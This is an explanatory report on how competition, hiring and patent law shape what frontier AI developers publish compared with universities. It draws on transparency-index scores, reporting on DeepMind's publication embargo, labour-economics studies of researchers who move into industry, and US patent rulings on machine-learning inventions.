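# Secrecy in AI companies and openness in universities: how patents and competition shape what frontier developers publish

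## What AI companies and universities publish, and how it changed

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer writes. University researchers in the field normally post their papers online and present them at conferences, and they often release their code. For about a decade the large technology companies did much the same. Today the companies that build the most capable systems withhold much of what they know about building them, and people inside and outside those companies disagree about whether they should.

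A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Capability research is meant to make models able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research is meant to find, measure or reduce harm from models, including harm from models acting against their developers' intentions. Many projects do some of both.

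A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A patent gives its owner a time-limited right to stop others from using an invention, in exchange for a public description of it. An embargo is a fixed delay between finishing research and being allowed to publish it.

### What there is to disclose

The labels "open" and "closed" are too coarse because a company that has just trained a model has several separate things it could make public.

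A developer can publish the ideas and methods behind a model in a paper: the design of the network (its architecture), the stages of training, and the techniques that made the training work. A rival who reads the paper can use them without copying anything else. Releasing the training code, the software that carried out the methods, saves rivals the work of rebuilding them. Few companies release it. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, covers 95 notable models from 2025. The developers of 80 did not release their training code, and only four made it open source.

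Most AI companies neither describe their training data (how much there is, which languages it is in, and where it came from) nor let outsiders inspect it.

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose developer releases the weights, with or without the data and methods that produced them. The usual alternative is an API, an interface through which customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. Developers offered 45 of the 95 models through an API in 2025, more than by any other route.

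Companies share test results more willingly than anything else, often in a system card, which is a developer's own report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 companies and found that 12 published tests of what their models could do. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Two released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the capability tests. None reported how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen without having the ability being tested.

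Finally, a company can choose whether to disclose that a model exists. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find serious security flaws, but gave access only to a small group of organisations, according to Anews, which cited the news site Axios. Companies can also use models internally without telling anyone outside, and no survey of published information can count those models.

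A company can be open about one of these topics and closed about another. Wan and colleagues asked a set of yes-or-no questions on each topic, and the table shows the share of questions on which each company had disclosed enough to earn the point. "Model information" includes size and architecture, and "safeguards" means protections the developer trained into the model.

| Company and model | Data properties | Computing power | Model information | Risks | Safeguards |
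|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 0% | 11% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 20% | 22% | 75% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 20% | 44% | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

OpenAI earned at most three of the 34 points available for disclosing what went into o3, but four of the five for disclosing its safeguards. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose weights anyone can download, showed nearly the opposite pattern. Whether a company releases its weights is a poor guide to how much else it discloses. Across all topics, DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26, all with open weights, while the business-software company Writer scored 72 without releasing its weights.

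### From open laboratories to embargoes

*Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) describes a decade in which technology companies lured academics away with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. OpenAI's founders went further when they announced it as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015. They said that they would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world.

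The best-known paper of that period is Google's *Attention Is All You Need*, published in June 2017, which introduced the Transformer, the network design that nearly all large language models now use. Google also patented the design, but anyone could read the paper, and OpenAI built its GPT series on the Transformer. As late as 2022, according to a count reported by Sifted, DeepMind alone produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, more than Stanford or Berkeley. So the old contrast between universities that publish and companies that don't was plainly wrong for AI only a few years ago.

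OpenAI made the first well-known exception in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and published a paper on how it worked, but released only a small version of the model and withheld the training code and dataset. It said it feared that people would use the full version to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Many researchers thought this was too cautious. OpenAI gradually released larger versions, and that November it released the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

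OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave detailed test scores and included a system card, but it left out the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data make-up and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. OpenAI had published GPT-2's method immediately and released the full model later. For GPT-4, it sold access to the model but withheld the technical details, and it gave no date for disclosing them.

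The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed how much money was at stake. By early 2024, Albergotti wrote, the top firms were asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing altogether. When he asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, he took the executive's look to mean no. Google had shared little about how Gemini, its main family of models, works. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but hold back capability findings for competitive reasons, a policy this report calls selective disclosure. Meta was the exception among the large American developers in releasing open weights for its leading models, though it has since turned away from that practice.

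The Financial Times reported on 1 April 2025 that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. A same-day summary on Investing.com, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), lists the main changes as a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement that researchers get several approvals before publishing. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, says the embargo applied to some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, the work that could not be published at all included papers with sensitive details of Gemini, comparisons that made Gemini look bad, and some papers that exposed flaws in other companies' systems.

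These accounts all come from a single source, the Financial Times, which relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The claims about how strictly managers applied the rules therefore rest on the word of seven people, some of whom had left. There is stronger evidence that DeepMind did tighten its publication rules. The company did not clearly deny it, replying that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies. In January 2026 its founder, Demis Hassabis, told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that because of commercial pressure some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore". He called this a shame, but understandable.

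### The measured trend

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT set up the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 to measure how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), they wanted to bring data to a muddled debate and push companies to share more. The index is useful here because anecdotes about a few famous companies could mislead.

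Two researchers independently score each company on 100 indicators, each worth one point, and then settle their disagreements. The company then has a chance to contest the result. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use and the policies around it.

The average score on the transparency index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Scores fell for seven of the nine companies included in both 2024 and 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral, a French developer, from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six, Anthropic five and Amazon two. IBM and Writer rose, with IBM reaching 95, the highest score in the index's history. Among the six companies scored in all three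 editions, Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025.

The fall from 58 to 41 reflects changes in the test and in the companies scored, as well as any growth in secrecy. For 2025 the researchers added 55 new indicators, left only nine unchanged, and deliberately made several of the revised ones harder. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) all scored in the bottom half, and without them the 2025 average is about 49. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report on their own practices, compared with 30% in 2025. The 2024 peak was partly due to these company reports, which disclosed information the companies had never published before.

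These factors don't explain all of the decline in disclosure. Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed the computing power used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Google was so late with its documentation for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers complained.

A further limit, more important here, is that most of the index's indicators have little to do with research. A company earns points for its terms of use, its whistleblower policy or a list of changes between versions, and all 13 companies published terms of use and a change log. A developer could stop publishing scientific papers and lose very few points. The index tracks corporate disclosure in general, and only a few indicators (architecture, training stages and objectives, code) cover what a rival or a university group would most like to know.

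The differences between companies are probably more informative than the trend. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places in 2025, and none of them trains models near the frontier. IBM put the total cost of a model in its Granite 3 series at about $10 million, which is very little by frontier standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 35 and 46. Wan and colleagues also noticed that developers revealed the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. This is roughly what one would expect if companies guard information in proportion to its value, though 13 companies are too few to prove it.

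Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index supports the same conclusion with different data. It uses a list of notable models that the research organisation Epoch AI selects by hand, so the figures describe prominent systems, not the whole field. In 2020, about as many of the listed models had open-source training code as had none available. By 2023 most developers were withholding it, and the gap has widened since. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest recent models. Another chapter, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), states that transparency fell in 2025 after improving the year before, but this appears to repeat the Transparency Index's result and shouldn't count as a second measurement.

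### Where the contrast is weaker

Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford who helped set up the Transparency Index, told Albergotti in 2024 that big technology companies still published many AI papers, but that these had become less likely to explain how the most advanced models work. The total from all kinds of institutions keeps growing, from about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, according to the AI Index. Only a small part of the literature has gone missing, the part on how to build the strongest systems.

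Universities are less open than their reputation suggests. Credit in science goes to whoever publishes first, so a group with a promising result will often keep it secret until the paper is ready, and may withhold the data or code for longer if it hopes to get a second paper out of them. The delay can last months, about as long as DeepMind's embargo. Unlike a company, an academic gets nothing for work that is never published, so the results nearly always come out eventually.

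Companies and universities also no longer do the same work. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, companies produced 87, universities produced one, and collaborations between them produced five. Zhang said that a lack of computing power for doctoral theses was among the problems Stanford researchers raised most often with his institute, and Stanford is better off than most universities. Even if every university group published everything it knew, readers would learn fairly little about training frontier models, because hardly any of those groups has trained one.

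## Why universities publish and companies do so only when it pays

University scientists can rarely sell their discoveries, so they are rewarded with credit, which goes to whoever publishes first. The sociologist Robert Merton, writing in the mid-twentieth century, held that a finding belongs to the whole scientific community and that its discoverer keeps only the recognition for having found it first. Partha Dasgupta and Paul David gave an economic argument for rewarding scientists this way in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994). A university can't easily tell how hard a researcher is thinking, but it can see who published a result first. Finding the same thing a second time adds little, so the reward goes to the first discoverer.

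*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) draws on earlier sociology to describe a cycle in which papers build a researcher's credibility, and credibility wins the posts and grants that pay for more papers. Universities and funders still rely heavily on counts of papers and citations. In many fields, most of the code academics share is poorly maintained and much of it doesn't run, because their careers depend on papers and hardly at all on code. Company researchers have more reason to maintain code, because it can earn their employer money.

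Dasgupta and David thought that academic and commercial research differ mainly in their rules about reward and disclosure, and much less in subject matter. The same person can run the same experiment at a university or a company. Many researchers who move to a company keep the academic view of what research is for. In May 2024, during an argument with Elon Musk on X, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that work isn't science unless researchers publish it in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

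*Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Williams 2015), presents an explanation by the economists Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein of why some research happens in universities even though companies can pay more. Scientists like to choose their own projects and accept lower pay for that freedom. Companies have to pay them more, but managers can assign everyone to the most profitable problem. The economists' example is a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. If each stage has an even chance of success, a figure invented here for illustration, the project is worth about $5 billion at the start of the last stage, and a few high salaries hardly matter. At the start of the first stage it is worth only about $10 million, so lower salaries matter a great deal. On this argument, research should begin in universities and move to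 companies in its later stages.

On this account, companies should take over a field as its results get closer to sale, which is roughly what happened in machine learning. But the model covers only who picks the projects, and a company that picks them could still publish the results.

### What a company gains by publishing

Publishing helps a company hire, and the best-known attempt to put a price on this is Stern (2004), *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job at leading universities and medical centres, and compared the different offers each had received. Comparing salaries between firms that let their scientists publish and firms that don't would be misleading, because the ablest people tend to get both more money and more freedom. His main sample, according to Williams, was 164 offers to 66 people. For each offer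 he recorded whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it encouraged it, and whether the recruit could continue earlier research.

Across different people, the more scientific jobs paid slightly more, though the difference could easily have been chance. Among offers to the same person, they paid about 17% less (the estimate was −0.19 on the logarithm of salary, which Williams rounds to a 20% discount). The pattern was similar when Stern left out the university jobs.

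People still use a figure of this size. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, puts the discount at roughly 20% and treats it as a reason for universities not to compete on money alone. But data on 66 biologists who were looking for work more than twenty years ago are weak evidence of what AI researchers want now.

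Scientists also differ widely in how much they value publishing, which an average hides. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to look for jobs. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. An earlier survey, *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010), found that PhD students who preferred industry cared less about the scientific life and more about salary and resources. A company can therefore keep secrets fairly cheaply if it hires people who care little about publishing.

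The scientists most willing to give up publishing may not be the most able. *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach's survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that the abler ones asked for more money to give up publishing. The 2014 survey suggests the same of candidates who rated their own ability highly or had trained at top institutions, though they were also more expensive to hire when they could publish. Both surveys asked people what they would accept, which is weaker evidence than Stern's real offers. But Stern's method can't show how much people differ, and those differences are more useful for a company to know when choosing whom to hire.

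A scientist's reason for wanting to publish also matters. Williams points out that Stern's data don't separate love of science from career planning. A young researcher may accept lower pay because papers will bring better offers later. If so, the employer saves on salary now but has trouble keeping the researcher a few years later, because each paper also makes its author better known to rivals.

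There is fairly direct evidence that AI papers work as advertisements. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) used records from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes its rejected submissions and referee reports. Among about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, it compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar referee scores and backgrounds. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. Among students and postdocs, it raised the chance of joining one of the conference's corporate sponsors within three years by 10 points.

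A company can get some of this benefit without publishing anything. Semafor reported that trading firms such as Citadel and Jane Street, which depend on keeping their methods secret, were recruiting at NeurIPS 2023, another of the field's main conferences. They offered money, and could use other organisations' papers to decide whom to hire.

Companies publish to learn from outside research as well as to recruit. They learn from it more easily when their own researchers belong to the community that produces it, because people discuss unfinished results with colleagues who have something to offer in return. Sauermann and Roach note that some firms reward their scientists for publishing, and that a firm may want papers more than some of its scientists do.

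Publishing can also set standards. The early software frameworks for deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) came from universities, but Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, both released for free, displaced them. When students learn on a company's tools, its recruits arrive already trained. Outsiders also write improvements that the company can use. And well-known papers impress customers and investors, who can't judge the technical work themselves but can see that other scientists cite it.

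### The publication rule

But a paper also helps competitors. Economists call the benefit that outsiders get from a firm's research a spillover. When a student benefits, the company loses nothing and may gain a recruit, but when a competitor benefits, the company has in effect paid for part of a product that may take away its customers. Google's Transformer paper had both effects.

One can put the gains and losses together in a simple rule. A company publishes a piece of research when

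**B + R > L × V + C**

B is the gain in recruitment and reputation. R is the patent income the company expects, which the next section discusses. L is the number of months of lead the company loses by publishing, and V is the value of each month. C is the cost of any embarrassment, liability or misuse that follows. The rule is simplified to make the arguments easier to follow, and the numbers in the table are invented. R and C are zero in all three cases.

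| Invented case | B | L | V, per month | L × V | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month's lead is worth little | $20m | 6 months | $1m | $6m | Publish |
| A month's lead is worth a lot | $20m | 6 months | $10m | $60m | Withhold |
| The same, after an embargo | $20m | 1 month | $10m | $10m | Publish |

The first two cases differ only in the market. The research is equally good in both, and the company's scientists are equally keen to publish it. With a six-month lead at stake, the company switches from publishing to secrecy once each month of lead is worth more than about $3.3 million. This could explain why companies stopped publishing after ChatGPT, even if their researchers valued openness as much as before.

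An embargo works by reducing L, which measures what rivals gain from the paper. If rivals would have found the method themselves in six months, publishing at once saves them six months, while publishing after five months saves them only one. With a five-month embargo, secrecy pays only if a month's lead is worth more than $20 million. An embargo can therefore be a real compromise, because a company that adopts one will publish some work it would otherwise have kept secret for good.

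If the paper in the third row also revealed a weakness in the company's own product, at a cost of $15 million, the total loss would be $25 million and the company would withhold the paper even after the embargo. C alone can be enough to make a company withhold a paper. DeepMind's reported refusal to publish comparisons that made Gemini look bad is hard to explain by lost lead, because a rival learns little about how to build a model from Gemini's poor result on a test.

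For a university group, V is close to zero because the group has no product and so no customers to lose. B covers nearly everything its members work for, so under the rule, the group should publish almost anything that is good enough.

The rule treats each paper as a separate decision, but recruits care about whether the company generally lets people publish. Holding back one paper barely affects recruitment, while holding back fifty may ruin the company's reputation as a place to do science. A manager who judges papers one at a time will therefore underestimate B every time, and the company may become more secretive than it would have chosen to be as a matter of policy.

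B also shrinks with delay. If a rival publishes the same result during the embargo, the company's researchers lose the credit, and some of them will leave. If the delay cut B from $20 million to $8 million, the company in the third row would withhold the result instead of publishing it.

More importantly, a company that publishes only when it pays ignores effects on outsiders unless they also affect the company. A paper may help thousands of students, or show other developers how to prevent a dangerous fault, but the company counts those benefits only if they improve its reputation. It counts harm to outsiders only as far as it expects to pay for it. Each company would also gain if all the others published, but its own papers do little to keep them publishing, so all of them can end up secretive and worse off. Whether frontier developers are in that position depends on how much they still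 learn from each other's papers, which is hard to know from outside.

Companies also don't decide the way a single person calculating what pays would. OpenAI's founders promised openness in 2015 because they believed in it, and governments can require disclosure whether or not it pays. The rule covers only publishing or withholding, but managers can also publish a result and leave out the detail that makes it work. And because nobody outside the company sees the real values, the rule can be made to fit almost any decision after the fact. It is more useful for predicting the direction of change. If V rises and nothing else changes, companies will publish less of the research that rivals could use.

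### Researchers who leave universities

B depends on how many good researchers insist on publishing, and on where else they could go. Both have changed as AI researchers have moved into business. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States by linking their papers to Census Bureau employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer other than a college, university or similar school, so it includes hospitals as well as Google.

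Pay is a large part of why academics leave for industry. The top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 a year in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, while pay for the top 1% in universities rose from about $301,000 to $392,000 (in 2015 dollars). The share of academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over roughly the 2010s, and among those under 40 it reached 6.6% in 2021. After 2017, when Google published the Transformer, young researchers moved more often to large, long-established firms, while their moves to other firms stayed flat.

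Schneier and Sanders cite a model, built on data from nearly seven million papers, of who is most likely to leave for industry. Researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

Akcigit and colleagues compared the output of academics who moved to industry with that of academics who moved to another university. This is better than a comparison with academics who stayed in their jobs, since both groups had decided to move. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year and receiving 530% more patents, relative to those who had changed universities.

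The relative increase in patents looks large because these researchers rarely patented before moving. They averaged about 2.1 papers and 0.06 patents a year, so the changes come to roughly 1.4 fewer papers and 0.3 more patents a year. The patent estimate is also imprecise, and the true increase could plausibly be anything from a doubling to an eighteenfold rise. Even if readers learned as much from each patent as from a paper, the added patents would replace only about a quarter of the lost papers.

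Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar fall with different data. They tracked about 150,000 computer scientists around the world and compared those who joined the six large firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) with those who took tenure-track university posts. Five years later, those at the firms were publishing 46% fewer AI papers and 65% fewer papers in other areas of computer science than expected from the academics' record. A rough calculation puts the loss from researchers choosing these firms at about 1,050 AI papers a year. The researchers warn that the figure is too high if people publish unusually often just before a move to attract an offer, and too low if those who moved would otherwise have kept improving.

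A thousand papers is a tiny number compared with the 258,000 AI publications that Stanford HAI counted for 2024. The comparison is loose, because Miserocchi and colleagues looked only at major conferences, where papers are harder to place and more widely read. They also found that people who joined the six firms produced more of the most-cited AI papers after the move, even as their total fell, so the companies were publishing some of their best work during those years.

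Akcigit and colleagues analysed job moves made between 2004 and 2018, and their data stop in 2021. Nearly all of this was before the companies began to restrict publication. Researchers who joined Google in 2015 could publish a great deal if they wished, yet on average people like them published far less than before they moved. Much of the drop must come from the job itself, since someone who is building a product has less time to write papers and less to gain from them. The 65% is therefore not a measure of secrecy. The fall may well be steeper for people who moved after 2022, but neither study can show it.

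Some academics take company jobs without leaving their universities. The share of university AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the true level is probably higher because payroll records omit most consulting. These researchers may have to keep what they learn at the company from their university colleagues.

The effect of all this on B isn't obvious. Higher pay makes the wage discount worth more. If Stern's 20% applied to people earning $1.94 million, which nobody has shown, a company could save nearly $20 million a year by letting fifty of them publish. But a researcher's wish to publish only costs an employer money if the researcher has somewhere better to go. Scientists can leave a frontier developer that restricts publication for one that doesn't, but when several restrict it, the main alternative is a university, with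 a fraction of the pay and far less computing power. Roach and Sauermann's evidence also suggests that the people who have already gone into industry are those who cared least about publishing.

Companies can also pay researchers not to publish. Schneier and Sanders mention a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. A firm prepared to spend that much can afford a 20% premium for giving up publication, and the premium is worth paying whenever a few months' lead is worth more. The researchers best able to insist on publishing are probably the few whom every developer wants to hire, but their papers would also help a competitor most.

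## What patents do to publication in AI

Governments grant patents partly to persuade inventors to give up secrecy. A patent usually expires 20 years after filing. In the publication rule, R is the income a company expects from a patent. The earlier examples set R at zero, and it is probably not much higher for most methods of building AI models.

### From filing to grant

To apply for a patent, a company files a description of the invention and a list of claims that define what it wants to stop others from doing. The Legal 500's *AI Patent Claims* (2026) explains that the description must let a skilled reader carry out the invention without an unreasonable amount of trial and error. In the United States, companies often start with a cheaper provisional application, which the patent office doesn't examine, and then have 12 months to file the full one.

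The filing date matters because examiners compare the invention with what was already public by then. In the United States, an inventor can publish first and still file within a year. In Europe, with narrow exceptions, anything the inventor made public before filing counts against the application, so a researcher who posts a paper even a day before filing usually loses the European patent.

So the safe order is to file and then publish. Researchers can post their paper the day after the company files, provided the application covers everything in the paper that the company wants to protect. Patenting delays a paper only by the time lawyers need to write the application, typically weeks, while DeepMind's reported embargo lasts six months.

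The patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after the first filing, even if it hasn't decided whether to grant the patent. A company that changes its mind can withdraw the application before then and keep the invention secret. In the United States, a company can also ask the office not to publish if it won't be filing abroad. Examiners check that the invention is new, not obvious, properly described and of a kind that can be patented. This can take three to five years, according to *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents*, a post on the intellectual-property blog IPKat. The company can't sue anyone for infringement until the office grants the patent.

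Under American law, a company that has sold products made by a secret method for more than a year can generally no longer patent the method, so it can't put off the choice between a patent and secrecy for long. A company may also publish a paper to prevent a rival from patenting a method, since nobody can get a valid patent on a method that somebody else has already made public.

### Why R is small for AI methods

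Patents work well for drug molecules. The molecule is in every pill, so the patent owner can check for copying by analysing a rival's pills. A rival who alters the molecule to avoid the patent may end up with something useless or harmful, and needs years of clinical trials to find out. A successful drug can sell for decades, and there is rarely any doubt that the law allows a patent on a newly made molecule.

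Patents on training methods are much harder to enforce. A rival trains its model inside its own data centres, and customers see only the model's answers, which rarely show which training technique was used. A patent owner needs some evidence of infringement before a court will order the rival to hand over its records. Frontier developers that withhold details of their architecture and training to protect their lead also hide any infringement.

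Training methods are also easier to design around. A rival infringes a patent claim only by using every feature in it, so replacing one feature is often enough to avoid infringement. An engineer can change one step of a training method and test the new version without a clinical trial. Methods also go out of date. A patent granted after four years of examination is worth little if developers dropped the method after two.

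The effects of these weaknesses multiply. Suppose an invention would earn its owner $100 million if everyone who used it paid. That figure and the others in this table are hypothetical.

| | Drug molecule | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a rival's use | 95% | 10% |
| Chance that the rival can't design around the patent | 80% | 30% |
| Share of the invention's useful life left after grant | 60% | 20% |
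| Chance that the patent survives in court | 70% | 50% |
| Expected income (R) | about $32m | $0.3m |

In the earlier example, a company that published stood to gain $20 million in recruitment and reputation and lose $60 million of its lead, so R would have to exceed $40 million for publication to pay. The drug patent would provide most of that amount, and the patent on a training method almost none. The calculation leaves out a patent's value as protection against lawsuits, which is often the main reason for having one.

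Managers in other industries have long rated patents below secrecy. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh, 2000) reported a 1994 survey of almost 1,500 research laboratories in American manufacturing. On average, managers estimated that being first to market had effectively protected about 53% of their new products, secrecy 51% and patents 35%. For new production processes, the averages were about 51% for secrecy and 23% for patents.

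Customers never see a training method, so it is more like a production process than a product, and the survey's lower figure, for processes, is probably the better guide. The main exceptions were drugs and medical equipment, where patents worked for about half of new products or slightly more. Managers' reasons for not patenting included that rivals could easily design around a patent and that it would give away information. When they did patent, about four in five wanted to block rivals from patenting related inventions, and more than half wanted protection from lawsuits. The survey is over thirty years old and didn't cover software companies, but the conditions that made patents weak for factory processes are at least as strong in AI.

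### What American law allows

American law doesn't allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematics. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the court looks for an "inventive concept" that makes the claim significantly more than the idea itself, and running the idea on an ordinary computer isn't enough. Machine learning consists largely of mathematics run on computers, so whether an invention can be patented depends heavily on how generally a judge chooses to describe it.

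The Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, first applied this test to machine learning patents in April 2025, according to *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*, a note on the case by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Recentive's patents covered using machine learning to schedule events and to generate maps for television networks. The court held that companies cannot patent applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data, even if the software does the job faster than people did. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

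The judges also limited their ruling to patents that don't disclose improvements to the machine learning models themselves (quoted in *“Do it on AI” claims are Abstract Ideas*, Crouch, 2025). This leaves frontier developers better placed than Recentive was, because improving models is their main business.

A DeepMind application soon gave the patent office a chance to say when such an improvement qualifies. Neural networks tend to lose an old skill when they learn a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. DeepMind's method estimates how important each parameter was to the first task, then penalizes changes to the important ones while training the model on the second. In March 2025 the office's appeal board rejected the application as an abstract idea, an objection it raised on its own initiative.

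A panel led by the office's director, John Squires, reversed that part of the decision in September in *Ex parte Desjardins* (Squires, 2025). Squires accepted that estimating the parameters' importance was mathematics, but found that the claim as a whole improved how the model operates. He criticised the board for equating any machine learning with an unpatentable algorithm, and argued that excluding AI from the patent system would endanger American leadership in the field. The office made the decision a precedent in November 2025. A month later, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) added it to the manual that examiners follow.

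DeepMind still didn't get its patent, because the panel left in place a separate rejection of every claim as obvious. By then, more than six and a half years had passed since the company filed its American application in January 2019. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, a well-known 2017 paper by several of the inventors, had already described what is recognisably the same method, so publication hadn't depended on the grant.

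The courts have stayed stricter than the patent office. In February 2026 the Federal Circuit ruled for Amazon against another company's machine learning patent (Law360, *Federal Circuit Finds Another AI Patent Directed At Abstract Concepts*, 2026). In July it struck down two patents on using a neural network to check photographs of the removable plastic aligners that straighten teeth. Some of the claims required training on more than 1,000 images. Lourie (2026) wrote for the court in *Dental Monitoring SAS v. Align Technology, Inc* that training on particular data is "incident to the very nature of machine learning" and so isn't a technical improvement. The ruling doesn't bind later courts, but it is a straightforward application of the Recentive decision.

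In March 2026, a court ruled on Columbia University's patents for detecting malicious software. According to The Legal 500, the court couldn't find the improvements Columbia relied on in the relevant claims. It held the claims abstract at the first step of the patent-eligibility test and sent the case back for the second. An applicant therefore has to write the mechanism behind an improvement into the claim. This makes the claim safer in court but easier to design around, because each added detail gives a rival another feature to leave out.

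According to Glass and Keane (2026), in *Patent Eligibility Bulletin*, the US patent office has become more permissive while the Federal Circuit applies *Alice* as rigorously as before. In April 2026 the office updated its advice on declarations, which applicants can submit as evidence that experts would see a real technical advance in the invention. Lawyers told Davis (2026), in *Even As USPTO Touts 'Open Door,' AI Faces Eligibility Hurdles*, that AI inventions had brighter prospects but that persuading the office could still be hard. The Supreme Court shows little sign of settling the matter. On 16 November 2026 it declined to hear two more challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach to computer-related inventions, according to Brachmann (2026), in *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*.

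This gap between the office and the courts lowers R even for a company that wins its patent. The company may publish a method, get the patent from a lenient examiner, and lose the patent in court years later when it sues. By then its rivals have read the description, and the company can't make the method secret again.

### Google's Transformer patent

Google filed its first patent application for the Transformer on 23 May 2017, and its researchers posted *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) the following month. Google filed a second provisional application in August and a full application on 23 May 2018. The public could inspect the application from 29 November 2018, according to the Canadian record of Google's application (2018). The US patent office granted *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) in July 2020, and the Canadian office granted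 its patent in October 2023.

Filing before publishing mattered because Google also wanted a European patent. The European Patent Office's *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2023) lists both 2017 filings. The paper couldn't count against anything Google had described in the May filing, but in Europe it could count against anything Google first added in the August one.

The patent covers a system that turns one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a German one. An encoder uses a technique called self-attention to represent each word as numbers that also reflect the surrounding words. A decoder then uses those numbers to produce the output. GPT models have no separate encoder, so a claim that requires one wouldn't directly cover them. Google obtained another patent, this one on decoder-only versions, in January 2023, according to Patent Leaderboard's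 *Issued Patents All Time*, a third-party list.

Google's patent application for the Transformer became public 17 months after the paper "Attention Is All You Need". OpenAI had already built its first GPT model by then, and researchers learned nothing new about the Transformer from the application.

Google doesn't appear to have sued anyone over these patents, although it could have used them in private negotiations without any public trace. It hasn't explained why it didn't sue, but it may have feared countersuits, a ruling that a patent was invalid, or the reaction of its own researchers. Difficulty of detection can't be the whole reason, because many developers openly say that they use Transformers, and anyone can check an open-weight model. The invention is also still current after nine years, and the main American patent should last until about 2038.

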